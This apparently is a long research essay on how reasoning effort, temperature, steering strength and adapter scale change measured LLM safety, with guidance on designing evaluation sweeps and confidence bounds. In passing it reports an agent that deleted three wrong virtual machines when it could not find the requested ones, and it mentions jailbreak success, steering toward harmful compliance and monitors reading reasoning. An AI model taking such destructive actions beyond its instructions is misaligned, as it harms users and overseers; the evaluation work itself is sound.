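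Expectations differ about whether more reasoning effort makes a model safer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the optimistic view that reasoning helps models follow the company's safety rules and resist attempts to get around them. A model that thinks for longer should have more chances to notice that a request is harmful. The pessimistic view is that whether the model will refuse is already determined when it starts to think, so more thinking changes little. The smallest Qwen3 model tested by Latif and colleagues gave more unsafe answers with thinking on, which is evidence against the optimistic view.

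### Harmful requests in fragments

The best evidence for the optimistic view comes from *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, which tests whether models refuse a harmful request that they have to piece together. The researchers used a language model to split each of 100 harmful requests into fragments, none of which contained the whole request. For example, one fragment might name an action and another its target. The model being tested must combine two fragments in the simplest version, follow a chain of three in the second, and infer an unstated link between four in the hardest. The prompt ends with a neutral instruction to describe the complete procedure. In some conditions, the researchers scattered the fragments through up to 64,000 tokens of text from old books.

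A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5. The safety ratio is the share of answers that scored below 5, so an answer that gave only part of the harmful procedure counted as safe. The table shows the ratio for GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, averaged over the three versions.

| Padding | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

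Without padding, medium effort gives almost the whole gain. High effort adds one more point, which could easily be chance, and the model writes more than twice as much reasoning. With 64,000 tokens of padding, going from medium to high effort adds 23 points, but the model still fully carries out more than a third of the harmful requests.

The study's main results for this model match the medium column. If a deployer relied on them but chose low effort to save money, the model would be safe 12% of the time with long documents instead of 40%. Testing with ordinary harmful requests would probably not have revealed the problem, because the model was safe at least 98% of the time when the text contained the full request.

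Results for the smaller GPT-oss-20b suggest that higher effort helps because the model more often recognises that the combined fragments are harmful. With 16,000 tokens of padding, it wrote an average of 311 characters of reasoning at low effort, 1,949 at medium and 3,884 at high, and its share of safe answers rose from 7% to 60% and then 76%. The share of answers in which it combined the fragments without recognising the result as harmful fell from 72.7% at low effort to 13.0% at high effort. The share in which it gave a warning but complied anyway fell less, from 20.3% to 10.0%.

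The researchers caution that this analysis is observational and that they could vary effort only on models with an effort setting and visible reasoning. They don't offer the result as a general explanation for all language models. They also compared effort levels only on harmful requests, so the models may have become better at recognising harm or may just have refused more requests of every kind.

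### Predicting a refusal from the first token

The evidence for the pessimistic view comes from *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, in which Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activation at the first token of its thinking, let the model finish responding, and had four classifiers vote on whether the final answer was a refusal. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, to predict the vote from that activation alone.

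On prompts not used to train it, the probe gave a randomly chosen refusal a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant answer 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. A second probe, given only the first word of the thinking, did little better than chance, so the information was in the activation and not in the opening word. Further probes showed that the signal becomes strong at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

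This doesn't prove the thinking is useless. Ri and colleagues point out that some prompts are so clear that a model can decide correctly without any thought. They therefore cut thinking traces off at various points and sampled eight final answers from each one. If q is the share of refusals among those answers, 4q(1 − q) measures how much they disagree, and an even split scores 1. After only 20% of the thinking, the average was already below 0.2, about the score of a 95-to-5 split.

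Reasoning text can make a model seem to deliberate when it doesn't. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. To test whether a switch mattered, Ri and colleagues sampled 100 final answers from just before it and 100 from just after. The refusal rate didn't change significantly in 71% to 92% of cases. When it did, it nearly always moved in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation happens, but rarely.

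The paper's most direct test for a deployer varied how much the models thought, either by cutting the thinking short and forcing an answer or by blocking the marker that ends it so that the thinking continued. The table gives each model's results at its normal thinking length, on difficult harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that sound alarming, followed by the general trend as thinking increased.

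| Model | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Trend with more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | answers more of both |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | answers more of both |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | answers more of both |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | refuses more of both |

More thinking mostly changed how willing these models were to answer any prompt, and didn't make them better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Deployers who raise the effort to get better maths should therefore check for more harmful answers from a model like Qwen3-8B and more false refusals from GPT-OSS-20B. Thinking past the normal stopping point changed little.

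However, cutting a trace short differs slightly from choosing low effort. A model trained with a low setting may learn to consider safety early in a short trace, whereas a trace that would have run to 2,000 tokens may be cut before the model considers safety. The main tests also didn't include any very large models.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The fragment study varied effort only on GPT-oss models, and GPT-OSS-20B is the one model in the table that became safer with more thinking. Some of the gain on fragments may therefore come from the same general shift towards refusal. The task could also explain the gain, because a model that hasn't yet combined the fragments has less information for an early decision. Running the fragment test on Qwen3-8B, and with harmless goals at each effort level, would help separate these explanations.

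### Defences that work inside the thinking

Some safety interventions add text to the model's reasoning, so their effect may depend on how much the model reasons. SafeRemind, one of the defences that Ri and colleagues tested, detects sudden drops in the model's uncertainty and inserts a reminder, up to three times per prompt, to consider whether the request is harmful. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, it cut the share of harmful prompts answered from 70.6% to 32.5% but raised the share of harmless prompts refused from 21.2% to 44.9%.

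Ri and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens of thinking in these tests. A low-effort trace of 311 characters is only about 80 tokens, which leaves few places for a reminder, and turning thinking off leaves none. A deployer who lowers the effort could therefore weaken the defence without changing the defence's own settings, much as a lower step count can disable safety guidance in an image generator.

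### Results that don't rise steadily

Safety can also improve and then worsen as effort increases. *RT-Safe* (2026) tests AI agents that act in a simulated physical environment in real time. OpenAI's Sol had a collision count of 36.8 at low effort (its default), 28.2 at medium and 31.5 at the higher setting. The higher setting therefore led to fewer collisions than the default but more than medium. Another model's count rose from 33.0 at its default to 81.2 at higher effort, and its responses became slower. One possible reason is that an agent that thinks for longer may be acting on an outdated view of its surroundings.

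*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) measured how often models put protecting a particular subject ahead of the consequences of their choice. For Kimi K3, the rate fell from 16.9% at low effort to 9.0% at high effort. Several other models also improved, but Sol got worse between its high and extra-high settings. The study found no pattern that held for every model. Testing only the lowest and highest levels would miss a reversal in between.

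### Nominal and realised effort

An effort setting may also fail to change how much the model thinks. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 18 dilemmas 40 times each at every effort level (720 prompts per level). The model did no visible thinking at the two lowest levels. It thought on 24 of the 720 prompts (3.3%) at high effort and on about a fifth at the top level.

The study found no clear effect of effort on the model's choices, which is unsurprising because the model did hardly any thinking. If effort acts only through visible thinking, moving from medium to high can change at most 3.3% of the answers. A safety evaluator who saw no effect in such a test might mistakenly take it as evidence that thinking has no effect on safety.

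Token budgets can be just as misleading. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents write and revise programs for simulated robots. It ran Claude Opus 5 with two thinking budgets, 32,000 tokens (labelled high) and 4,000 tokens (labelled low).

| Claude Opus 5 | 32,000-token budget | 4,000-token budget |
|---|---|---|
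| Median thinking per session, first program | 17,800 tokens | 18,600 tokens |
| Median thinking per session, revisions | 21,200 tokens | 15,400 tokens |
| Median thinking per turn | 420 tokens | 387 tokens |
| Success of first program | 41% | 57% |
| Success after two rounds of feedback | 81% | 74% |

The budget applies to each request separately. The model thought for only about 400 tokens in each of a session's roughly 40 turns, so even the smaller limit was nearly ten times what a typical turn used. The researchers therefore treat the two rows of results as repeat samples of one model, and the gap of 16 points between the first programs shows how much results can vary without any real change in effort. Someone who trusted the effort labels could instead conclude that low effort produces better first programs and high effort produces better revisions.

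Evaluators should record how many thinking tokens the model used and the share of prompts on which it didn't think at all. They should compare results on the same prompts at different settings. Within a single setting, long traces tend to come from harder prompts, so comparing long and short traces would partly measure prompt difficulty.

Deployers can't always get this information. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) says that users can't see how much reasoning they receive or whether it affected the outcome, and recommends that providers specify what each level controls. In its tests of eight models on four benchmarks, models often solved more tasks at higher effort but failed some that they had solved at lower effort. Similarly, a model could score better on safety on average at high effort but comply with some harmful requests that it refuses at low effort.

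### What system cards report

Developers publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards, but few of the cards discussed here include results at more than one effort level. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.45% of clearly harmful single-turn requests in standard mode and to 99.06% with extended thinking. Failures therefore fell by about two-fifths, from 1.55% to 0.94%. The margins of error are 0.46 and 0.36 points, so the difference of 0.61 points is only just larger than the combined margin of about 0.58. The requests were also plain ones in English, on which the model had little room to improve.

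The GPT-5.6 card says that performance will be shown as a curve across effort levels instead of a single score. But its tables on disallowed content give one figure per model and omit the effort level. For the flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, 93.4% of answers to difficult prompts about violent crime were acceptable, as were 70.8% of answers to difficult prompts involving gore. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the claim that reasoning helps models resist attempts to bypass safety rules, but its main safety comparisons are between models, not effort levels. It also plots resistance to multi-turn jailbreaks against the number of attempts (a worst-of-k curve). A separate curve for each effort level would let deployers check the claim about reasoning at the level they use.

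High effort may bring a different kind of risk in agents. In simulations of coding work inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took actions that a user would strongly object to more often than its predecessor did, although such actions remained rare. In one case, the model couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, so it chose three others and ran a destructive clean-up on them. No test of refusals would detect this kind of failure. OpenAI suspects that part of the increase comes from the model's greater persistence at the highest effort levels, which its staff use widely, but the system card doesn't isolate the effect of effort, so this remains a guess.

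Longer reasoning also makes some misbehaviour easier to catch. OpenAI measured how well a second model could detect problems such as destructive actions by reading the first model's reasoning, and detection generally improved as the reasoning got longer. Lowering the reasoning effort may therefore make the agent less persistent and also leave the second model less reasoning to check.

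## How to design a sweep over settings

Published safety results rarely cover more than one effort level, and researchers often tune other settings informally. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the usual way of choosing a steering strength as ad hoc. A planned sweep costs more, but it gives deployers results at the settings they will actually use. It has seven steps:

1. List the settings the deployer can change, and check that each one takes effect.
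2. Fix a range for each setting. For settings that belong to the safety intervention, include zero.
3. Choose units that mean the same thing across models and methods.
4. Measure safety and utility at every operating point, using the same prompts each time.
5. Choose an operating point on one set of prompts, by a rule written down in advance.
6. Freeze that point.
7. Test it on prompts that nobody used to choose it.

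### Settings and ranges

Requesting a setting doesn't always change the model's behaviour. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested a temperature of 0.5 from every model, but two OpenAI reasoning models accepted only 1.0, and the developer of Kimi K2.5 lists its temperature as fixed. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had language models choose targets for a simulated distillation column. Rosenthal requested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning off, but the hosting company's software ignored the request and the model reasoned anyway. Evaluators should therefore record both the setting they requested and the one the model ran with.

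A sweep should cover the values deployers use and extend some way beyond them. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), developers usually recommend temperatures from 0.6 to 1 for reasoning models, because lower ones can cause repetitive loops. A poor result at temperature 0 may therefore come from looping. A sweep that stops at 1 would miss the higher temperatures, where average refusal rates begin to shift.

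### Units

The multiplier on a steering vector is a poor unit of steering strength because vectors and activations differ in length. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers, most of them steering methods, and swept each adjustable method over its own range. On the smaller of the two Gemma models tested, the best strengths ran from 0.8 to 14, but the method at 14 didn't necessarily steer 17 times as hard as the one at 0.8.

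Raj reports a relative strength, which compares the length of the added vector with the typical length of an activation:

η = |α| × m / r

Here α is the multiplier, m is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer. Suppose the vector has length 10 and the multiplier is 1. At a layer where activations have an average length of 100, η is 0.1. At a layer where they average 20, η is 0.5, so the same multiplier disturbs the model five times as much.

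*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* used a multiplier of 3 on all six models, so some of the differences between those models may come from steering at different strengths relative to the size of their activations. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) steers models specialised in code, maths and medicine, and attributes the differences in their best strengths to the size of their activations.

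### Raj's protocol

Raj studied four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 combinations. Raj divided the questions about each behaviour into three sets, one for building the steering vector, one for choosing the layer and strength, and one for the final test. For refusal, the sets contained 275, 92 and 91 questions. Each question had two possible answers, and the behaviour score was the average probability the model gave to the answer that showed the behaviour.

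The procedure for each behaviour was as follows:

1. Steer at every layer with multipliers of −1 and 1, and find the layer where the two scores differ most.
2. Test the nine layers around it at nine multipliers from −2 to 2, and keep the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions.
3. At that layer, run three general benchmarks at each multiplier: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (common sense).
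4. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on each benchmark. Rule out a multiplier if the lower end of any interval shows a loss larger than the budget, which is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.
5. Of the multipliers that remain, keep the one that changes the behaviour most in the intended direction.
6. Freeze it, then test it on the unused behaviour questions and on a second set of benchmark questions.

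Step 4 is strict enough that a multiplier which lowered accuracy by 2 points would fail a 3-point budget if the interval ran from a loss of 0.5 points to a loss of 3.5, because the upper end exceeds the budget. A frozen point passed step 6 if the lower bound on its behavioural gain was above zero and all three benchmarks again stayed within the budget.

| Capability budget | Combinations with a nonzero multiplier | Survived the final test | Share of nonzero points | Share of all 56 |
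|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

Raj reports survival as a share of the nonzero points, which understates the difference between the first two budgets. With a 1-point budget, the search left 32 of the 56 combinations unsteered, and 16% of all 56 ended with a usable vector. A 3-point budget raised that share to 71%, and a 5-point budget added only three more combinations.

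The average behavioural gain was almost the same on the final test (0.124) as on the questions used for selection (0.125). When the allowed capability loss was 1 point, most failures came from exceeding that limit. Of the 24 frozen settings, 23 still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit.

Some of those failures may be noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose a vector changes 4% of a model's answers to 1,500 benchmark questions, half for the better and half for the worse, so it does no harm overall. The standard error of the change in accuracy is √(0.04 / 1,500), or about 0.5 points, which puts the lower end of the interval about 1 point below the measured change. This harmless vector would fail a 1-point budget about half the time on each benchmark. An evaluator would need about 6,000 questions to halve that margin. Some vectors will also pass the first test by luck, and they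 are likely to fail when the evaluator repeats it with new questions.

Raj chose the layer before measuring capability, which meant running the benchmarks at one layer instead of nine. But a neighbouring layer might give nearly the same behavioural gain with less damage, and this procedure would never find it. *SteeringSafety* (2025) instead tried combinations of layer and strength on a validation set and kept the one with the best average score.

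### Other rules for choosing the point

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also chooses a strength on separate calibration questions, then keeps it fixed for three pass-or-fail tests of control of the behaviour, preserved capability and robustness to changes in the prompt. Because the strength is chosen for control alone, a method can fail the capability test even if it would have passed all three tests at a slightly lower strength. Raj's rule avoids this by excluding harmful strengths before comparing the gains.

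A useful rule for near-ties, from Ding and colleagues, is to prefer a strength whose neighbours also do well over an isolated peak. BarrierSteer's result for Gemma at a strength of 0.1 looks like such a peak. Rosenthal applied similar logic to temperature. With reasoning off, one model controlled the column almost perfectly at temperatures up to 0.6 but did much worse at 0.8, so Rosenthal chose 0.3, well below the drop.

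Yang and colleagues chose one strength for each method using the same English prompts they used to score that method, which they acknowledge may make the scores somewhat optimistic. They kept that strength for tests in other languages and with less training data.

### What a frozen point can miss

Raj tested the settings frozen under the 3-point budget on tasks that the budget didn't cover. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. With only 64 questions, the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, so this test is better evidence of a general problem than of which vectors cause it. On Wikipedia text, perplexity rose by 6.6% on average, and by more at higher relative strengths.

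The vectors also behaved differently when the models wrote free text instead of choosing between two answers. Another model graded each response from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Average grade in free text | Steered away from the behaviour | Unsteered | Steered towards the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

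Steering towards refusal didn't increase refusal in free text, and steering in either direction increased hallucination. A deployer who relied on the two-choice questions could add a steering vector that fails to make the model more cautious.

When Raj steered Llama 3.1 away from refusal, the model was still generating text after 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts. Raj removed those prompts before grading, so the table leaves them out. Users in deployment would still get such unfinished responses, so an evaluation should count them as a separate kind of failure.

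Changes in the prompt can also weaken an intervention whose settings are fixed. Ding and colleagues used a common method to steer Llama 2 7B against hallucination, and the method's control score fell from 0.78 to 0.67 when they added text giving the model a role. Yang and colleagues tested their chosen strengths in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller Gemma model, instructions in the prompt kept their full effect, while steering with a simple difference of averages kept 46% of its effect. The final test should therefore include the languages and prompt formats that the deployer's users will use.

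### Comparing methods with different settings

Relative strength works for methods that add a vector, but some methods rotate the activation and leave its length unchanged. The angle of rotation can serve as a common unit for both kinds of method. If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation, a relative strength of η turns the activation by arctan(η), which is about 11 degrees for 0.2 and 45 degrees for 1.

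In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used angles to compare ways of steering models to comply with harmful requests. They swept the rotation methods from 0 to 180 degrees and the multiplier for plain vector addition from −10 to 10.

The angle settings are less comparable across methods than they appear. For two of the methods, including their own, COAST, Nguyen and colleagues set the target alignment by multiplying the cosine of the chosen angle by the size of the activation's existing alignment with the steering direction. If the existing alignment is 0.2, a setting of 60 degrees gives a target of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and turns the activation by only about 6 degrees. These two methods are comparable with each other but not with a third, Angular Steering, which uses 60 degrees as the target angle within a fixed plane.

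Comparing methods at settings that give the same result avoids this problem, because the comparison doesn't depend on the units each method uses. For example, at the same attack success rate, COAST kept accuracy on ordinary tasks up to 20 points higher than vector addition did.

An evaluator can compare the safety of safety interventions at settings where their utility is equal. The two invented adapters in the opening section illustrate this. In the table, values between the tested scales are linear interpolations.

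| Utility kept (invented data) | Safety, adapter A | Safety, adapter B |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 52 | 56 |
| 86 | 71 | 71 |
| 84 | 90 | 78 |

Adapter B is better for a deployer who can give up only 2 of the original 90 points of utility, and adapter A is better for one who can give up 6. A comparison at a single level of utility would not have shown this, so an evaluator should report several levels or the whole curve.

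Yang and colleagues plot whole curves, with the strength of the concept on one axis and average damage on the other. On both models, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than written instructions without causing more damage. The damage score is an equal average of 11 measures, including jailbreak success, bias and maths. If jailbreak success rose by 60 points and nothing else changed, the score would rise by only 0.055. The most effective steering method scored 0.11 and 0.12 on the two models, so a score that looks ordinary could include a serious loss of safety. A sweep should therefore plot safety on its own axis.

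### Fine-tuned models and fair baselines

A comparison is also unfair if one method gets more tuning than another. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) studies models that a deployer has trained further for a particular task. It compares ordinary LoRA training with SafeLoRA, which adjusts a trained adapter to preserve the model's safety training. For each model and task, there were 20 versions to choose from, with different adapter sizes, layers and amounts of training. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on two tasks.

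| Version chosen | School maths: correct | School maths: harmful answers | Science: correct | Science: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9% | 5.1% | 48.1% | 5.1% |
| LoRA, most accurate | 68.5% | 6.9% | 74.1% | 3.6% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 49.7% | 2.5% | 67.7% | 3.3% |

How SafeLoRA compares with LoRA depends on the task and on the rule for choosing a SafeLoRA version. On school maths, the safest version loses nearly all the benefit of the training, while the most accurate one keeps almost all of it and still has less than half of LoRA's harmful rate. On science, the most accurate version is less accurate and more harmful than LoRA.

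The comparison leaves out the safest LoRA version, which might also have slightly lower accuracy and far fewer harmful answers. Without it, the table can't show how much of the safety gain comes from SafeLoRA and how much from selecting for safety.

Choosing the version with the lowest measured harmful rate also favours lucky results. Suppose all 20 versions had a true harmful rate of 5%, and the evaluator tested each on its own random sample of 1,840 prompts. The lowest measured rate would be about 4% on average. Using the same prompts for every version would usually reduce this effect, but only a fresh test of the chosen version removes it.

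Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that evaluators should first decide what the trained model has to do well and then measure safety in the versions that do it. Harmful answers generally became more common early in training and less common later, while accuracy on the task kept improving. An evaluator who stopped training after one or two passes through the data could report a loss of safety in a version that few deployers would use.

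Broken output is another reason to measure capability. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 4B often answered harmful requests with a single letter. The safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, flagged many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, and the measured harmful rate was 48.7%, compared with 27.0% for the original model. In the steering studies, judges tended to make the opposite mistake and count broken text as safe. Scoring the coherence of answers to the safety prompts would reveal both errors. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend perplexity for this purpose.

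### Bounds for one setting and for many

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 harmful prompts at one operating point and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When there are no failures, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

Suppose the evaluator sees no failures in 1,000 trials at each of 20 operating points. The evaluator can't conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3% at all of them. If the true rate were 0.3% everywhere and the tests were independent, each point would have a 5% chance of showing no failures. The chance that at least one point showed none would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, so an evaluator who looked only at points with no failures would often be misled.

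The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of points, here 20, so each bound may be wrong only 0.25% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^1000 = 0.0025 gives an upper bound of about 0.6%. All 20 bounds then hold together with at least 95% confidence, even if the results at different points are related.

| Trials at each point, no failures | Bound for one point | Bound for 20 points at once | Bound for 200 points at once |
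|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.60% | 0.83% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.30% | 0.41% |

Covering more points weakens the bound only slowly, although every added point needs its own trials. Restoring the 0.3% bound at 20 points takes 2,000 trials at each, or 40,000 in total. If the deployer will lock the model to one operating point, choosing that point with a rough sweep and testing it on 1,000 fresh prompts takes far fewer trials. The ordinary 0.3% bound then applies if there are no failures.

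These bounds assume that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the model will receive. An attacker who searches for prompts that work can succeed more often than the bounds suggest.

### Dividing the budget

An evaluator with money for 1,000 answers at each operating point could use 1,000 prompts once or 100 prompts ten times. For an average failure rate, more prompts are nearly always better. With m prompts and k answers to each, the variance of the average is

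B / m + W / (m × k)

where B is the variance of the failure rate between prompts and W is the average variance between answers to the same prompt. Extra answers reduce only the second term.

Suppose 10% of prompts produce a harmful answer half the time and the rest never do, so the average failure rate is 5%. B is then 0.0225 and W is 0.025.

| Use of 1,000 answers (invented data) | Standard error of the failure rate |
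|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 0.7 points |
| 100 prompts, 10 answers each | 1.6 points |
| 20 prompts, 50 answers each | 3.4 points |

Using fewer prompts also makes the bounds above less reliable. If 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, a random set of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of including none that fail. In that case, the evaluator would see no failures in 1,000 answers and calculate a bound of 0.3%, when the true rate is 1%.

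Measuring a worst-of-k rate still requires repeated answers to each prompt, as does labelling individual prompts at higher temperatures. A sensible compromise is to run a large set of prompts once at every operating point and a smaller set many times. If the intervention involves training, some of the budget should go to a second or third training run, because constitutional adapters trained with different seeds gave very different results.

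Using the same prompts at every operating point makes comparisons more precise, because differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. In the earlier example, where a vector changed 4% of answers, the standard error was 0.5 points. With a separate set of 1,500 questions for each measurement and an accuracy of about 65%, it would be 1.7 points.

Evaluators can also save money by starting with a rough search. In a model with 32 layers, Raj's first two stages cover at most 136 nonzero combinations of layer and multiplier, compared with 256 for a full search. Yang and colleagues ran their cheaper tests on all 500 concepts and the expensive ones on 50. In a safety sweep, evaluators should use the rough search to find the worst operating points as well as the best. They should retest the worst points on new prompts in the second stage, because some will have looked bad by chance.

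### Settings that interact

The smallest sweep changes one setting at a time and holds the others at their defaults. With four temperatures, two values of top-p and five adapter scales, this takes 9 operating points, whereas testing every combination takes 40. The smaller sweep works if each setting has the same effect whatever the others are, but safety settings often interact.

In an invented example at temperature 1, a safety adapter makes the odds of a refusal 10,000 to 1 at full scale and 100 to 1 at half scale. Doubling the temperature reduces the odds to their square root, as in the two-token model.

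| Chance of a harmful answer (invented data) | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter scale 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Adapter scale 0.5 | 1% | 9% |

A sweep that changed one setting at a time would find that each change raises the failure rate to about 1%. Adding the two increases gives a predicted rate of about 2% for both changes together, but the actual rate is 9%.

Rosenthal's test of a Nemotron model covered every combination of five temperatures, three values of top-p and three reasoning settings, with five runs of each, for 225 runs in total. At temperature 1.0, the model was unstable with reasoning off, and turning reasoning on made it stable. A temperature sweep with reasoning off would have ruled out 1.0, and one with reasoning on could have missed the instability. Rosenthal measured how accurately the model controlled a column, so the result shows that the settings interact,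 but not that they affect harmful answers.

The leakage tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues give direct evidence about safety. If they had varied temperature only at a top-p of 0.2, the lowest nonzero value they tested, they could have concluded that temperature was harmless.

A partial design needs fewer runs than a full crossing. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which tests language models as stand-ins for people in business experiments, crossed temperature with 15 truncation settings. It varied top-p, top-k and min-p one at a time, using five values for each and leaving the other two at their defaults. Crossing all three methods would have taken 125 settings per temperature. The partial design can detect an interaction between temperature and any one truncation method, but not between two truncation methods.

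Steering strength and temperature are an obvious pair to test together, because both change the odds of a refusal. Yang and colleagues sampled every answer at temperature 1, *SteeringSafety* used temperature 0, and Raj used greedy decoding for free text. None of them varied both settings, so a deployer who plans to run a steered model at another temperature has to measure that combination.

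## What counts as a robust result when the deployer chooses

A sweep gives an evaluator a table of results, and the same table can support some claims about safety and refute others. It helps to separate four claims, which need increasing amounts of evidence:

- A point claim says that the model is safe at one stated operating point.
- An average claim says that it is safe on average over the settings people really use.
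- A range claim says that it is safe at every operating point in a stated range.
- A frontier claim says that one intervention is safer than a named rival at every level of utility a deployer might need.

A model that is safe at every setting in a range is also safe on average over that range. The frontier claim, that one intervention does better than another at every setting, requires the most measurement. But it only compares the two interventions, so the better one can still be unsafe.

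The next table has invented results for two safety adapters, M and N, on the same model. In this example, "safe" means giving harmful answers to at most 5% of harmful requests, and the figures are exact. The second column shows the share of the model's real use at each scale.

| Adapter scale (invented data) | Share of use | M: harmful answers | M: tasks completed | N: harmful answers | N: tasks completed |
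|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 40% | 90% | 40% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 12% | 88% | 15% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 4% | 86% | 8% | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 84% | 3% | 81% |
| 1.25 | 10% | 3% | 79% | 1% | 77% |

The point claim holds for both adapters at scale 1. The evidence is a test on fresh prompts at that scale, reported with the temperature, effort level and every other setting the deployer could have changed. The result doesn't extend to scale 0.5, where both adapters fail.

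For the average claim, the evaluator multiplies each harmful rate by its share of use and adds up the results. M passes with 4.8%, and N fails with 6.5%. Only the company that runs a model can know these shares, so nobody can make this claim about weights that strangers have downloaded. The shares should also be based on harmful requests rather than all requests. If the people who run M at scale 0 send ten times as many harmful requests as everyone else, M's average rises to 7.7% and it fails too. Even a correct average understates the harmful rate for customers of a company that runs M at 0.5, where the rate is always 12%.

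M passes the range claim from 0.75 to 1.25, where its worst rate is 4%, but not from 0.5 to 1.25. N passes only from 1 to 1.25. With real data, the evaluator would need confidence bounds that hold at all the tested points together. The evaluator also has to account for untested scales, such as 0.9, which may not behave like their neighbours. With min-p truncation, for example, the two-token model in the section on temperature never failed at a temperature of 1.9 but failed one time in 11 at 2.0. One solution is to offer deployers a menu of tested values instead of a slider.

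To test the frontier claim, the evaluator picks a minimum utility and finds the lowest harmful rate each adapter can reach without going below it. A deployer who needs the model to complete 84% of tasks can get a harmful rate of 2% with M and 8% with N. One who needs only 77% can get 1% with N, while M never goes below 2%. The claim that M is better at every level is therefore false. M is better for deployers who need between 78% and 88%. Above 88% the two adapters tie, because the deployer can only reach that utility by switching the adapter off.

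### The off switch

Neither adapter can meet a range claim that includes scale 0, because at 0 the model is the original, which gives harmful answers to 40% of harmful requests. Improving the adapter can't change that. The same problem affects steering strength and the strength of safety guidance. When a setting controls how strongly an intervention is applied, including not at all, a claim of safety at every setting is false unless the original model was already safe enough.

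The frontier claim still holds despite this objection, because two rival adapters on the same model tie when both are off. That makes it a natural claim for a research paper. But even if M beats N at some useful level of utility, every deployer may leave M off.

Ordinary settings usually don't turn a safeguard off. No temperature removes refusal training from a model's weights, so a safety claim about every temperature from 0 to 1 could be true, and a sweep could support it. But an ordinary setting can sometimes disable a safeguard without making that obvious. Safety guidance that starts after ten steps does nothing in a four-step run, and a defence that inserts reminders into a model's reasoning does nothing when the deployer turns reasoning off. A claim that holds over a stated range therefore has to give limits for these settings too. For instance, a minimum strength for safety guidance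 means little without a minimum step count.

Developers can still claim that the model is safe as long as the deployer keeps its settings within a stated range. How useful that claim is depends on whether anyone can enforce the range.

### Hosted models and downloadable weights

A company that hosts its own model can enforce a range of settings by rejecting requests that fall outside it. According to Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Opus 5, the API returns an error if developers set temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. With the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, developers could set temperature or top-p, but not both. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* similarly requires developers to leave out temperature and top-p whenever the model reasons, and two of the models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, always reason.

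| What a deployer can change | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Terra | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and top-p | No | No | Only with reasoning off | Yes |
| Reasoning effort | Five levels | Five levels | Five levels, or none | Whatever the model supports |
| Turning reasoning off | Only at high effort or below | No | Yes | If the model supports it |
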